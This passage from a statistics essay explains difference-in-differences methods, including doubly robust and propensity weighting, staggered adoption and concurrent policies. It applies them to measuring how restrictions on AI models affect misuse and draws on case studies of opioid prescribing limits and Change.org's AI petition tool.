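with the odds weights from before. They prove that this recovers the effect on the restricted if either the model for e or the model for m is right, hence the name "doubly robust". The 16 regions make it easy to see why.

| Weights | Predicted change, m(X) | Restricted part | Comparison part | Estimate |
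|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (3 and 1/3) | Wrong (15 everywhere) | 17 − 15 = 2 | 25 − 15 = 10 | −8 |
| Wrong (all equal) | Right (30 and 10) | 17 − 25 = −8 | 15 − 15 = 0 | −8 |
| Wrong (all equal) | Wrong (15 everywhere) | 17 − 15 = 2 | 15 − 15 = 0 | +2 |

This protection applies when a model has the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true relationship is a curve, but not when a characteristic is missing from the data. An analyst with no data on crime would get both models wrong, as in the bottom row of the table.

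*Medicaid waiver-based housing supports in a safety-net setting* used a doubly robust estimator to study housing help for patients in Boston. Monthly health spending fell by an estimated $634 per patient relative to the comparison group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of $1,277 to a rise of $9.

### When the people in the data change

The formulas so far use the change in each unit, so the analyst must observe the same units twice. Surveys often sample different people each time. Suppose that under-25s report 10 incidents of misuse per 100 people and older people report 5, and that under-25s are 40% of those surveyed in a restricted country before a block and 20% afterwards. The average falls from 7 to 6 although nobody's behaviour has changed. Sant'Anna and Zhao have a version of their estimator for repeated surveys, but it assumes that the mix of people stays the same.

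Stuart and colleagues proposed a way to deal with a changing mix, which the emergency-department protocol adopts. The analyst sorts people into four groups (restricted before, restricted after, comparison before, comparison after) and fits a model that gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Everyone then gets the weight

probability of being in the restricted group before / probability of being in one's own group

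so that all four groups resemble the restricted group before the restriction. In the survey above, each young person in the later round gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and each older person 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, up to a constant that cancels out, and the average returns to 7. *Impacts of the Seattle Sweetened Beverage Tax on the Perceived Healthfulness* weighted its respondents in this way to resemble those surveyed in Seattle before the tax.

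The method requires that all four groups include people of every kind, and that trends be parallel once the mix of people is held constant. It also assumes that the young people who remain in the data behave like those who left. This assumption is doubtful after a ban on misuse, because the people who leave may be the ones who had been misusing the model.

### Opioid limits in San Francisco

*Evaluating the Effects of Opioid Prescribing Policies on Patient Outcomes* (Rowe, Eagen and colleagues, 2021) is a useful parallel because it concerns limits on a legal product that some people misuse. In 2013 and 2014, a San Francisco clinic serving mostly poor and homeless patients tightened its policies on opioid painkillers. It set rules for patients who asked for early refills or reported lost pills, required urine tests at least once a year, and set up a committee to discuss difficult cases. These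 measures came too close together to assess separately, so the researchers estimated their combined effect.

The researchers compared 151 patients at this clinic with 122 at another clinic in the same network, which had no formal policy to reduce prescribing. The propensity score included age, gender, ethnicity and education. For the 18 months before the first policy, it also included drug and alcohol use, emergency visits, warning signs such as early refill requests, and average opioid dose. The researchers applied Abadie's estimator to each year. The average dose at the first clinic had been 265 milligrams of morphine or the equivalent.

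| Year after the first policy began | Estimated effect on average dose | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −52 | −110 to −11 |
| 2 | −106 | −195 to −35 |
| 3 | −99 | −199 to −24 |
| 4 | −73 | −160 to +4 |

The policies seem to have cut doses by up to about 40%. The estimated reduction shrank in the fourth year as doses at the other clinic also fell. Some patients may have got opioids elsewhere. In the third year, use of opioids prescribed to somebody else or bought illegally was an estimated 5.2 percentage points higher than it would have been without the policies (interval −0.1 to 11.2).

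After weighting, the groups still differed by slightly more than the usual limit on 3 of the 20 characteristics, with a largest difference of 0.12. That check used weights of 1/e and 1/(1 − e), which make each group resemble the full set of patients. Abadie's formula in its standard form makes the comparison patients resemble the restricted ones, so the balance table may describe a slightly different comparison from the one that produced the results.

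HIV status is a bigger worry, because the second clinic specialised in HIV and 96% of its patients in the study were HIV-positive, compared with 16% at the first. The researchers did not list HIV status among the characteristics in the score. They argued that it might affect how much patients were taking, but that they had no reason to expect it to affect the trend. That is plausible, but they had little choice, because the second clinic had only five HIV-negative patients to represent the 127 at the first. With HIV status as the only characteristic in the score, those five would each have needed a weight of about 25, and the effective number of comparison patients would have been 7 instead of 122.

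The study may have missed part of the effect because patients had to attend an interview in 2017 or 2018, which excluded anyone who had died and probably many who had left the clinic. An internal count at the first clinic found that the number of patients on long-term opioids fell 52% between 2012 and 2015, compared with 15% in the study's sample. A researcher who recruited X users a year after a ban would have the same problem.

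### When no comparable unit exists

Overlap means that every kind of restricted unit has some chance of being unrestricted. Sant'Anna and Zhao write it as e ≤ 1 − ε for some small positive ε. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* (Basu, Meghani and Siddiqi, 2017) makes the stronger assumption that every unit could have ended up in either group. The weaker condition is enough for estimating the effect on restricted units, because unrestricted units of a kind that nobody restricts get a weight of zero.

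Suppose the developer in the example had restricted all eight high-crime regions. Their score would be 1, which gives a weight of 1/0, and there would be no unrestricted high-crime region to apply it to. The six comparison regions would all be low-crime and would all change by +10, so their weighted average change would be +10 whatever the weights. The restricted regions, eight high-crime and two low-crime, would change by an average of (8 × 22 + 2 × 2) / 10 = +18. The estimated effect would be 18 − 10 = +8, when the true effect is −8.

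A developer that restricts every model above a risk threshold creates the same problem. The models below the threshold are weaker, and their misuse may take different forms and grow at a different rate. No weighting can make them comparable to a model above it that was open to everyone. A doubly robust estimator would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that the trend in misuse among weaker models extends to stronger ones.

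One option is trimming, which drops the restricted units that have no counterparts, for instance those with scores above 0.9. In the changed example, that leaves two restricted regions, both low-crime, and an estimate of 2 − 10 = −8. This matches the effect on all ten restricted regions only because the effect is the same everywhere. Trimming estimates the effect on restricted units that resemble some unrestricted ones. Moving the cut-off changes which units the estimate covers, so the analyst should choose it before seeing any outcomes.

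Overlap weights do this gradually. *An R Vignette to the PSweight Package*, a guide to weighting software, describes them as one of a general class of balancing weights. Restricted units get a weight of 1 − e and comparison units a weight of e, so units whose status was most predictable count least. In the original example, with six high-crime regions restricted and two not, these weights make both groups half high-crime and half low-crime, and raise the effective number of comparison regions from 3.4 to 6.

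Overlap weights achieve this gain by estimating a different effect, so *Estimating Effects After Weighting* lists the average effect in the overlap separately from the effect on the restricted. Suppose the restriction had prevented 10 reports in each high-crime region and 2 in each low-crime one. The effect on the restricted would still be (6 × −10 + 2 × −2) / 8 = −8, but overlap weights would give −6, which describes the borderline cases. That figure would help a developer decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but it would be less useful to a legislator who wanted to know what restricting the most dangerous models achieves.

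### Should past misuse go into the score?

Statisticians disagree about whether to balance the groups on past misuse, even though restrictions tend to follow high misuse. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, cite earlier work by Daw and Hatfield, who found that matching on past outcomes can bias an estimate that would have been correct without it. Weighting has the same problem, although it adjusts how much each comparison unit counts instead of pairing restricted units with similar comparison units.

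Suppose that restricted forums average 140 abusive posts a month and comparison forums 100, and that both would stay level without the restriction. Plain difference-in-differences is then correct. An analyst who instead matches on last month's posts picks comparison forums that happened to reach 140. Regression to the mean then brings those forums down, perhaps to 120. Subtracting that fall of 20 makes the restriction look worse than it was by 20 posts a month.

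On the other side, past outcomes contain information about traits nobody has measured, such as how organised a forum's abusers are. If those traits make misuse grow faster, matching on past misuse removes part of the bias. Ham and Miratrix work out the balance between the two. In the simplest version of their model, with one hidden trait and one earlier period, let G₀ be the gap between the groups before the restriction and G₁ the gap there would have been afterwards without it. Let r be the reliability of the outcome, meaning the share of its variation within a group that comes from lasting differences and not from month-to-month noise. Then

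bias without matching = G₁ − G₀

bias with matching = (1 − r) × G₁

| | Gap stays at 40 | Gap would grow from 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0 | 60 |
| Matching, r = 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Matching, r = 0.9 | 4 | 10 |

When the gap is growing, matching is better if the reliability r is greater than G₀/G₁, which is 0.4 here. Using several earlier months raises r because the noise averages out. If one month has a reliability of 0.5 and the noise is independent from month to month, six months together have a reliability of 0.86.

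Ham and Miratrix applied their guidelines to a study of 2,400 Missouri schools that tested whether losing a head teacher lowers maths scores. Scores at the schools that lost one had already been declining, so the plain parallel trends assumption was hard to believe. Ham and Miratrix concluded that matching on both past scores and school characteristics had probably reduced the bias. This is much less of a concern in the San Francisco study, because average doses at the two clinics were already close, at 265 and 276.

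The formulas above assume that lasting traits determined which units were restricted. If a regulator instead restricts any forum that passes 160 posts in a month, whatever caused the increase, posts would later fall back equally in restricted forums and in comparison forums that also reached 160, so matching on that month's posts removes the bias. An analyst should therefore find out how the developer or regulator decided which units to restrict before choosing the variables for the propensity score.

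### Balance and later events

Balance on measured characteristics doesn't rule out later events that affect only one group, like the police action in the phishing example. Basu and colleagues call the assumption of no such events "common shocks" and describe it as untestable.

A weighted study of urban renewal in Barcelona, *Short-term health effects of an urban regeneration programme in deprived neighbourhoods* (Bartoll-Roca, López and colleagues, 2024), shows the difficulty. The city spent €150 million on 16 poor neighbourhoods, and the study compared them with 17 others using health surveys from 2016 and 2021. Weights based on age, occupation, employment, origin and length of residence removed the measured differences between the groups. Poor mental health fell from 43.9% to 39.8% among women in the neighbourhoods with the most spending per resident, but rose from 22.5% to 33.9% among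 women in the comparison neighbourhoods. The estimated benefit was therefore 15.5 percentage points, of which 11.4 came from the deterioration in the comparison group. The COVID-19 pandemic began between the two surveys. If it was harder on women in the comparison neighbourhoods for some reason not included in the propensity score, the estimate would wrongly count the difference as a benefit of the programme, and the balance table would not reveal the error.

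## When units are restricted at different dates

The Barcelona study compared one period before the renewal with one period after it, and the pandemic began between them. If the city had renewed its neighbourhoods in several waves, the researchers could have made a separate comparison for each wave, and a single shock would have been less likely to distort all of them. Limits on AI models often come in waves. For example, developers admit partners in batches, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok on different dates.

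Statisticians call it staggered adoption when units are restricted at different dates. Until the later units are restricted, they can serve as a comparison group for the earlier ones, showing what happens without the restriction. They often resemble the earlier units more closely than never-restricted units do, because the same developer or regulator eventually chose to restrict them too.

In a staged release, every unit instead starts out restricted. The event is gaining access, and the units still waiting form the comparison group. The analyst estimates how much access increased misuse among the units that got it first. If the developer admitted trusted partners first, this estimate probably understates how much misuse the restriction prevents among those still waiting.

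### How the usual regression goes wrong

Most applied researchers analyse such data with a two-way fixed-effects regression, according to Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*. It has the form

Y = unit effect + date effect + β × D

where D is 1 while a unit is restricted and 0 otherwise. The unit and date effects remove constant gaps and common shocks, as the two subtractions did in the simple case, and researchers read β as the effect of the restriction. With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences estimate.

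With more dates, β is a weighted average of many such estimates, each comparing a group that changes status with one that does not. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that some of these estimates, known as forbidden comparisons, use a unit that is already restricted as the control for one that has just become restricted. *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) explains his result.

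An invented example with two units shows the problem. Misuse would have stayed level in both without the restriction, so every negative number is a true effect.

| Misuse relative to period 1 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early unit, restricted from period 2 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Late unit, restricted from period 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Between periods 2 and 3, the late unit changes by −2 and the early unit by −6 − (−2) = −4. With the early unit as the control, the estimate is

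−2 − (−4) = +2

Between periods 1 and 2, the early unit changes by −2 while the late unit, still unrestricted, does not change, so this comparison gives the correct answer of −2. The other comparison gives +2 because the restriction's effect on the early unit was still growing, which makes the restriction seem to increase misuse. The regression weights the two comparisons equally here, so β is zero.

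In terms of the true effects, β = (−2) − ½ × (−6) + ½ × (−2) = 0. The early unit's effect in period 3 has a negative weight, so the more misuse the restriction prevents in that unit and period, the less effective it appears. If that effect had been −10 instead of −6, β would have been +2.

The problem disappears if the effect is the same in every unit and constant from the first day. That is unlikely for misuse, since people who lose a tool look for another. An effect that fades produces the opposite error. Suppose the restriction changes misuse by −6 in a unit's first restricted period and by −2 in its second, so that misuse rises by 4 between the two. The sound comparison gives −6, the forbidden one gives −6 − (+4) = −10, and β is −8, which is larger than the effect in either period.

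Freedman and colleagues simulate a larger case in which American states gain access to sulfa drugs, an early treatment for bacterial infections, in 1930, 1940, 1945 or never. With each year of access, the drugs reduce deaths from influenza and pneumonia by a further 7.5, 5 or 2.5 per 100,000, depending on the wave. Comparing the 1940 states with those that never got the drugs gives the correct estimate of about −25, but comparing them with the 1930 states gives +54. This forbidden comparison carries 18% of the weight in the regression, whose overall estimate is that the drugs raised mortality by 5.1 per 100,000 (p = 0.03).

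### Effects by cohort and date

The remedy of Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, is to estimate each effect separately and average afterwards. A cohort is the set of units first restricted on the same date, g. Its effect at a later date t is

ATT(g,t) = average of (Y¹ − Y⁰) at date t over the units in cohort g

The analyst takes the cohort's change in misuse from g − 1, the last period before its restriction, to date t. The analyst then subtracts the change over the same interval in a comparison group made up only of units still unrestricted at t, whether they face the restriction later or never.

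Each cohort also gets its own propensity score, the probability that a unit belongs to that cohort rather than to the comparison group, given its earlier characteristics. As before, the weights are the odds calculated from this score. Separate scores matter if, for example, a developer restricts large countries in April and small ones in July, because each cohort then needs a different mix of comparison countries. Overlap has to hold for each cohort separately.

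In the example with two units, this method can estimate only the early unit's effect of −2 in period 2, because by period 3 there is no unrestricted unit to compare with. Adding a third unit that stays unrestricted, with its outcome level at 0, lets the method estimate all three effects: −2 and −6 for the early unit, and −2 for the late one. The analyst can then average them in several ways.

| Rule for averaging | Calculation | Result |
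|---|---|---|
| Every restricted unit counts equally in every period | (−2 − 6 − 2) / 3 | −3.3 |
| Each cohort counts equally | (−4 − 2) / 2 | −3 |
| First period of restriction only | (−2 − 2) / 2 | −2 |
| Period 3 only | (−6 − 2) / 2 | −4 |

All four are correct answers to different questions, so the analyst should choose the rule before seeing the results. A legislator asking how much misuse a law has prevented so far needs the first. To see whether the effect builds up, an analyst would compare the effect in the first period of restriction (−2) with the effect in the second (−6), but only the early unit has a second period. Freedman and colleagues suggest including only cohorts that the data cover for the whole window, so that the mix of units stays the same throughout.

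Averages by time since adoption are useful for studying AI tools because the tools' effects can change quickly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied this estimator, among others, to open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It found faster development in the short term and more complex code in the long term, which a single average would have hidden.

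Pooling the cohorts can reintroduce bias if the restricted and comparison units are spread differently across dates. Suppose a restriction has no effect. Nine units become restricted in April, when misuse is rising by 20 everywhere, and one in July, when misuse is flat, with ten comparison units on each date. Misuse rises by an average of 18 in the restricted units and 10 in the comparison units, so a pooled estimate would be +8. Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences*, first weights the comparison units to resemble the restricted ones on each date, then rescales the weights so that April counts for nine-tenths of both groups. In this example, that brings the estimate back to zero.

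Callaway and Sant'Anna's method still depends on parallel trends. They applied it to American minimum wages from 2001 to 2007, when states raised theirs on different dates and the federal minimum stayed at $5.15 an hour. They found that increases tended to reduce teenage employment, whereas a two-way regression that allowed for regional trends showed no such reduction. But they also found evidence that similar states had not followed parallel trends before the increases, and they advised readers to treat the result with care.

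### Which estimator to use

Several other estimators also avoid forbidden comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025) used simulated data to test four methods, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's in both its propensity-weighted and doubly robust forms. They simulated between 500 and 5,000 people in 30, 50 or 100 clusters, such as clinics, with everyone in a cluster starting treatment together. They ran each setting 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

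With 30 clusters, the intervals generally contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Two-way Mundlak regression, which fits one large model with separate terms for cohorts and dates, had the smallest errors, but its intervals contained the true effect least often. For effects by cohort and date with 30 clusters, they did so in only 60% to 85% of runs. Propensity weighting alone had the largest errors in most of those tests. For few clusters, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues recommend the doubly robust version for effects by cohort or by time since adoption, and the interaction-weighted estimator for a single overall average. That estimator is a regression that estimates each cohort's effects separately before averaging them.

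Adding clusters improved the results, but adding people to the same clusters did not reliably reduce bias. A developer that restricts ten million accounts country by country, across 12 countries, therefore has a sample of 12 for this purpose.

The choice of estimator made less difference in a real case. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues also studied a new way of paying doctors in Hawaii, which an insurer introduced in waves from 2016. With every method, they estimated that it reduced visits, by 0.1 to 0.2 per patient in the first year for the first cohort.

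### An AI tool that reached Australia late

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, a study of Change.org, shows what researchers can learn from a staggered rollout of an AI product under good conditions. The site's writing tool, built on an OpenAI model, drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Change.org released it in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023 and in Australia in late December. The study covers the eleven weeks to mid-December.

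The researchers collected 1,517,433 petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main comparison uses 279,131 of them, all in English, from the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing the tool and the 11 weeks after its launch. They left out the 26 weeks in between, from April to September 2023, when the company was testing the tool on some users in the first three countries. Nobody outside the company knew which users had it, so those weeks could not be counted as either before or after the tool's introduction.

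| Outcome | Level before | Estimated effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 39 to 68 |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to 1.0 |

The average similarity between petitions also rose by 23%. The tool clearly changed the writing, but there is no sign that it won petitions more support. Whether it reduced support is less certain. The intervals in the table are clustered by country, and four clusters are too few to be reliable, so the researchers' main analysis clusters by month instead. In that analysis, the fall in signatures is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the fall disappears in a doubly robust version that adds four characteristics,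 such as the share of petition writers who were new to the site.

That doubly robust version was only a secondary check. The researchers had planned to use propensity weighting in the main analysis but dropped it because they had no reliable data on characteristics from before the launch, and the tool may have affected the characteristics they could measure.

As a further check, they built a synthetic control for each of the three early countries from Australia, New Zealand and India, which all got the tool late. New Zealand and India had followed different trends, so they could not be used in the main comparison. The estimates were similar in direction and size to the main ones. They also tested a false launch date a year earlier, in October 2022, and found no significant effects. Australia's own launch provides more evidence. The word "implement", which the tool often uses, appeared in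 fewer than 1% of petition titles before the launch and in 4% to 5% afterwards. Its share jumped in October in the three early countries and around December in Australia.

The study worked mainly because the delay had nothing to do with petitions. Two Change.org employees told the researchers that internal logistics had held up the Australian launch. Users had little reason to change their behaviour in advance, since they learned of the tool only after starting a petition. Uptake was also high. By the last week, a detector classed 68% of petitions in the three early countries as AI-written, against 28% in Australia, where people could still use ChatGPT and similar products. Because those products were available, the estimates measure what the site's own tool added to them. A developer needs the same information when deciding whether to restrict one model among many.

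The tool launched in all the early countries on the same day, and the analysis ends before it launched in Australia, the comparison country, so there is only one cohort and no forbidden comparison. When the researchers extended the period to the end of December, the effect on writing style faded in the last two weeks, as one would expect once Australia had the tool.

Misuse would be much harder to study this way. Petitions are public, plentiful and easy to assign to a country, and the people who write them have no reason to hide them. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails leaves no such record, and can pose as a user from another country. Developers also tend to delay access where they expect trouble, rather than for logistical reasons. Even on Change.org, the method didn't work for the number of people writing petitions, the outcome most like a count of misuse, because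 that number had followed different trends in the early and late countries before the tool arrived. The researchers had to use a forecasting model instead, which estimated a change of −354 writers, with a 95% range from −2,167 to +1,263.

### How frontier releases break the assumptions

Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that a unit, once restricted, stays restricted, but Indonesia lifted its block on Grok after about three weeks. If an analyst codes the country as restricted from 10 January onwards, the analysis estimates the effect of starting a block, whether or not it stayed in place. *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies Accounting for Time-Varying Covariates* (2026) distinguishes this from the effect of keeping a treatment in place. Suppose that a block prevents 10 incidents a week for three weeks and none after it ends. Over an eight-week study,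 it prevents an average of 30 / 8 = 3.75 incidents a week, far fewer than a permanent block would.

Some newer methods allow reversals. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) covers treatments that can decrease as well as increase. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025), a guide to related software, describes comparing units that switch with units that started in the same state and have not yet switched. To study the lifting of Indonesia's block this way, an analyst would need a similar country that kept its own block, but Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted theirs by about the same time.

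Ustyuzhanin treats each switch on or off as a separate episode, assuming that only the recent history of restriction affects misuse. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because someone who learns to run an open model at home during a three-week block still knows how to do it after the block ends. A country that has lifted a block may therefore not return to its earlier state.

General release removes the last units without access, so an analyst can estimate the effect of early access only up to that day. The Change.org study had to stop for this reason when Australia got the tool. Withdrawing a model from everybody, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, also leaves no comparison units. Even before the last comparison units disappear, having fewer of them makes estimates less precise, as happened at later dates in the simulations by Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues.

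The method also assumes that people do not react before the restriction starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the usual wording, that future treatments have no effect on past outcomes, is trivially true because causes come before effects. Researchers need to assume instead that neither the decision to impose the restriction nor people's knowledge of it affects outcomes before the start date.

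Suppose the announcement of a block sets off a month-long rush, in which abusive posts on a forum rise from 100 a month to 130, and they fall to 90 in the first month of the block. Comparison forums stay at 100 throughout. The estimated effect is −40 posts a month if the baseline is the last month before the block, but −10 if it is the month before the announcement. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) advises dating a treatment from its announcement if people are likely to respond to the news. On that basis, the policy caused a net 20 extra posts over the two months, with 30 more during the rush and 10 fewer in the first month of the block.

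Users who expect access soon can also distort the comparison group. A criminal who knows that a better model will open to the public in July may put off a project in June, which makes misuse among people without access look unusually low. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues therefore urge caution when using units that are still waiting as a comparison. Units that never change status avoid this problem, though they may differ more from the rest. When the analyst can't tell how much people reacted in advance, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a way to test how much the results depend on those reactions. The analyst sets limits, separately for each cohort, on how fast anticipation could have grown and how far trends could have diverged.

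Even a sound estimate can go out of date. Restricting a model in April may prevent a lot of misuse if nothing else can do the same job, and very little in July if a rival has caught up. The effect may also fade because the restricted users have found ways round the limit. Staggered dates can help to tell these explanations apart, provided that the cohorts are similar and some units remain unrestricted:

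| Invented effects on monthly incidents | April cohort in April | April cohort in July | July cohort in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model catches up | −20 | −5 | −5 |
| Restricted users gradually find ways round the limit | −20 | −5 | −20 |

If a rival has caught up, a new restriction in July achieves as little as the April one does by then. If users need time to get round the limit, the new restriction works as well at first as the April one did. In the rival case, averaging over each cohort's first month would give −12.5, which was not the effect in either month. A developer deciding in August whether to keep the restriction needs the July figure of −5.

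## Separating the restriction from changes made at the same time

A rival's new model is only one of the things that can alter misuse while a restriction is in force. Police make arrests, legislatures pass laws, and developers tighten filters in the same week as they close accounts. Whether an analyst can separate a restriction from such a concurrent change depends on which units the change reached, and when:

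- A change that affects all units equally, such as the better spam filter, does no harm, because differencing removes it.
- A change that reaches only some of the restricted units, or reaches them at other dates than the restriction did, will bias a simple comparison. An analyst who knows where and when it happened can estimate the two effects separately.
- A change that arrives together with the restriction in every restricted unit, and nowhere else, is inseparable from it. No weighting of the comparison units can tell the two effects apart.

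Comparing weighted units with different restriction dates can separate a restriction's effect from that of another change made around the same time only if one was in place without the other in at least a few units or for at least a few months.

### A police campaign in the 16 regions

In the earlier example, a developer restricted a model in eight of 16 regions, six of them high-crime, and the restriction lowered fraud by 8 reports per 100,000 people in each. Suppose that police also run an anti-fraud campaign in all eight restricted regions, which lowers reports by another 5. The high-crime restricted regions now change by 30 − 8 − 5 = +17 and the low-crime ones by 10 − 8 − 5 = −3, which averages (6 × 17 − 2 × 3) / 8 = +12. The weighted comparison regions still change by +25, so the estimate is

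12 − 25 = −13

The analyst would credit the restriction with preventing 5 reports that the police prevented. The balance table would look as good as before, with 75% high-crime regions in both groups, because it describes the regions before either measure began. A doubly robust estimator would also give −13.

Adding the campaign to the propensity score does not separate its effect from the restriction's. The campaign ran in all the restricted regions and no others, so every score is 1 or 0 and overlap fails completely.

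Now suppose the campaign reaches only four of the eight restricted regions, three high-crime and one low-crime. The other four have the same mix.

| Restricted regions | Average change | Weighted comparison change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with the campaign | (3 × 17 − 3) / 4 = 12 | 25 | −13 |
| Four without it | (3 × 22 + 2) / 4 = 17 | 25 | −8 |

The restriction alone prevented 8 reports, and the campaign prevented 5 more. An analyst who pooled all eight regions would have estimated an effect of −10.5, which falls between the restriction's effect (−8) and the joint effect (−13).

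This works because the two halves were alike. If police had chosen the regions where they expected fraud to grow fastest, the comparison would mix the campaign's effect with that growth. The −8 comes only from regions without a campaign, so applying it to the others means assuming that the restriction works equally well alongside a campaign. It might not, because police may already have arrested the fraudsters who used the model.

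Differences in start dates, like differences between regions, can separate the restriction's effect from the campaign's. If the campaign started in all eight regions six months after the restriction, the estimate would be −8 for the first six months and −13 afterwards. But a restriction whose own effect grew from −8 to −13 would produce the same estimates. The separation is more reliable if the gap between the two dates varies by region, because a drop that follows the campaign's start date in every region is hard to explain in any other way.

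### Shared events that hit some units harder

Even an event that reaches every unit can bias the estimate if it affects the restricted units more than the others. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, call this "history interacting with group". Suppose a company releases a strong open model, which adds 10 fraud reports in every high-crime region and none in low-crime ones. Weighting prevents this bias because both weighted groups are three-quarters high-crime, so the release adds an average of 7.5 reports per region in each group. Weighting would fail if the increase depended on something the analyst had not measured, such as how well organised the local fraudsters are.

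When another event coincides with the restriction and affects units differently depending on their prior level of misuse, Hasegawa and colleagues propose using two comparison groups, one with less misuse than the restricted units beforehand and one with more. In an invented example, the restricted units start at 100 reports and the comparison groups at 60 and 140. The release of an open model raises reports by 10% everywhere, and the restriction prevents 8. Reports then change by +2 in the restricted units, +6 in the lower group and +14 in the upper one. The two estimates are 2 − 6 = −4 and 2 − 14 = −12, and the true effect of −8 lies between them. The estimates bracket the true effect as long as the event's effect steadily rises, or steadily falls, with whatever hidden trait makes misuse high. The analyst should sort units into the lower and upper groups using data from before the baseline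 period, or regression to the mean will distort both estimates.

Hasegawa and colleagues applied bracketing to Missouri's repeal of a law that had required a permit to buy a handgun. They estimated that the repeal raised gun homicides by between 0.9 and 1.3 per 100,000 people, or 17% to 27%. However, bracketing only deals with events shared with the comparison states. Missouri also adopted a "Stand Your Ground" law, which widens the right to use force in self-defence, at about the same time, so the estimate may include the effect of that law as well as the repeal.

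### How large the error can be

Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies* by simulating policies with known effects. They took real opioid death rates for the 50 American states over 18 years, picked states at random to adopt two imaginary policies, and lowered the death rates by a fixed amount after each policy's start date. They then checked whether standard models could recover the effect of one of the policies, using 5,000 simulated datasets for each set of conditions.

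In the main comparison, 30 states adopted both policies in random order, and each policy cut deaths by 10% as soon as it started. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the true effect, when the model left out the other policy.

| Time between the two policies | Autoregressive model | Two-way fixed-effects regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 82% | 90% |
| 3–4 years | About −7% | 45% |

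An error of 90% means estimating that a policy cut deaths by 19% when it cut them by 10%. The estimate also includes nearly all of the other policy's effect.

The autoregressive model predicts each year's deaths from the previous year's and estimates a policy's effect in the year it starts. A second policy that begins three years later changes a different year's deaths, so it adds little bias to that estimate. The two-way regression in effect compares all the years before the first policy with all the years after it, so its estimate also includes some of the second policy's effect.

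When Griffin and colleagues included both policies in the autoregressive model, the bias fell below 2% whatever the gap between them. But when the policies were at most a year apart, the estimates varied much more from one dataset to the next, and a researcher could easily conclude that an effective policy had done nothing. They suggest gaps of at least three to four years for the autoregressive model and six to seven for the two-way regression. Restrictions on AI models rarely last that long. Weekly data might make shorter gaps workable, but only if the effects also appear within weeks.

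Three further results matter for anyone planning to model two changes jointly:

- Order matters. When the policy under study always came first, by a year or less, the model overstated its effect by 11% to 23% and understated the later policy's by 6% to 24%. No state ever had the later policy without the earlier one, so the data held less information about it. Free accounts on X are in the same position, since all of them lost Grok's image tool before X announced its filter.
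- Gradual effects are harder to separate. When each policy took three years to reach its full effect, the variance of the estimates was eight times as large for policies at most a year apart.
- Units with only one of the changes are valuable. Adding five or ten states that had adopted just one policy reduced both the bias and the variance.

These simulations are kind to the models in one respect, because each policy had the same effect in every state. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that when effects differ, each policy's coefficient can absorb part of the other policy's effect, even though both are in the regression. Take four equally large groups of regions, where nothing else is changing:

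| | No restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No police campaign | 0 | −8 |
| Police campaign | −2 | −14 |

The restriction prevents 8 reports wherever it applies. The campaign prevents 2 where it runs alone and 6 in the restricted regions, perhaps because police there are better funded. A regression with one term for each measure averages the two differences between the columns, −8 and −12, and gives an estimate of −10 for the restriction. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose an alternative estimator that avoids this contamination by the campaign's effect. In the table, comparing the two groups without a campaign gives the correct estimate, −8, but uses only half the data.

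Many researchers have not tried to separate one policy's effects from those of others. Griffin and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 94 of 145 studies of opioid policies controlled for no other policy. Controlling for some other policies doesn't solve the problem either. Two studies that Griffin and colleagues cite, both of prescription monitoring programmes, adjusted for entirely different lists of other policies.

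### Policies that travel together

Joint modelling needs the two changes to vary independently, but governments tend to adopt related measures together. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, examined 13 databases that record when and where governments adopted 502 social policies, from tobacco taxes to family leave. They found that for 65% of the policies, the other policies in the same database could predict more than 90% of the policy's variation across places and dates.

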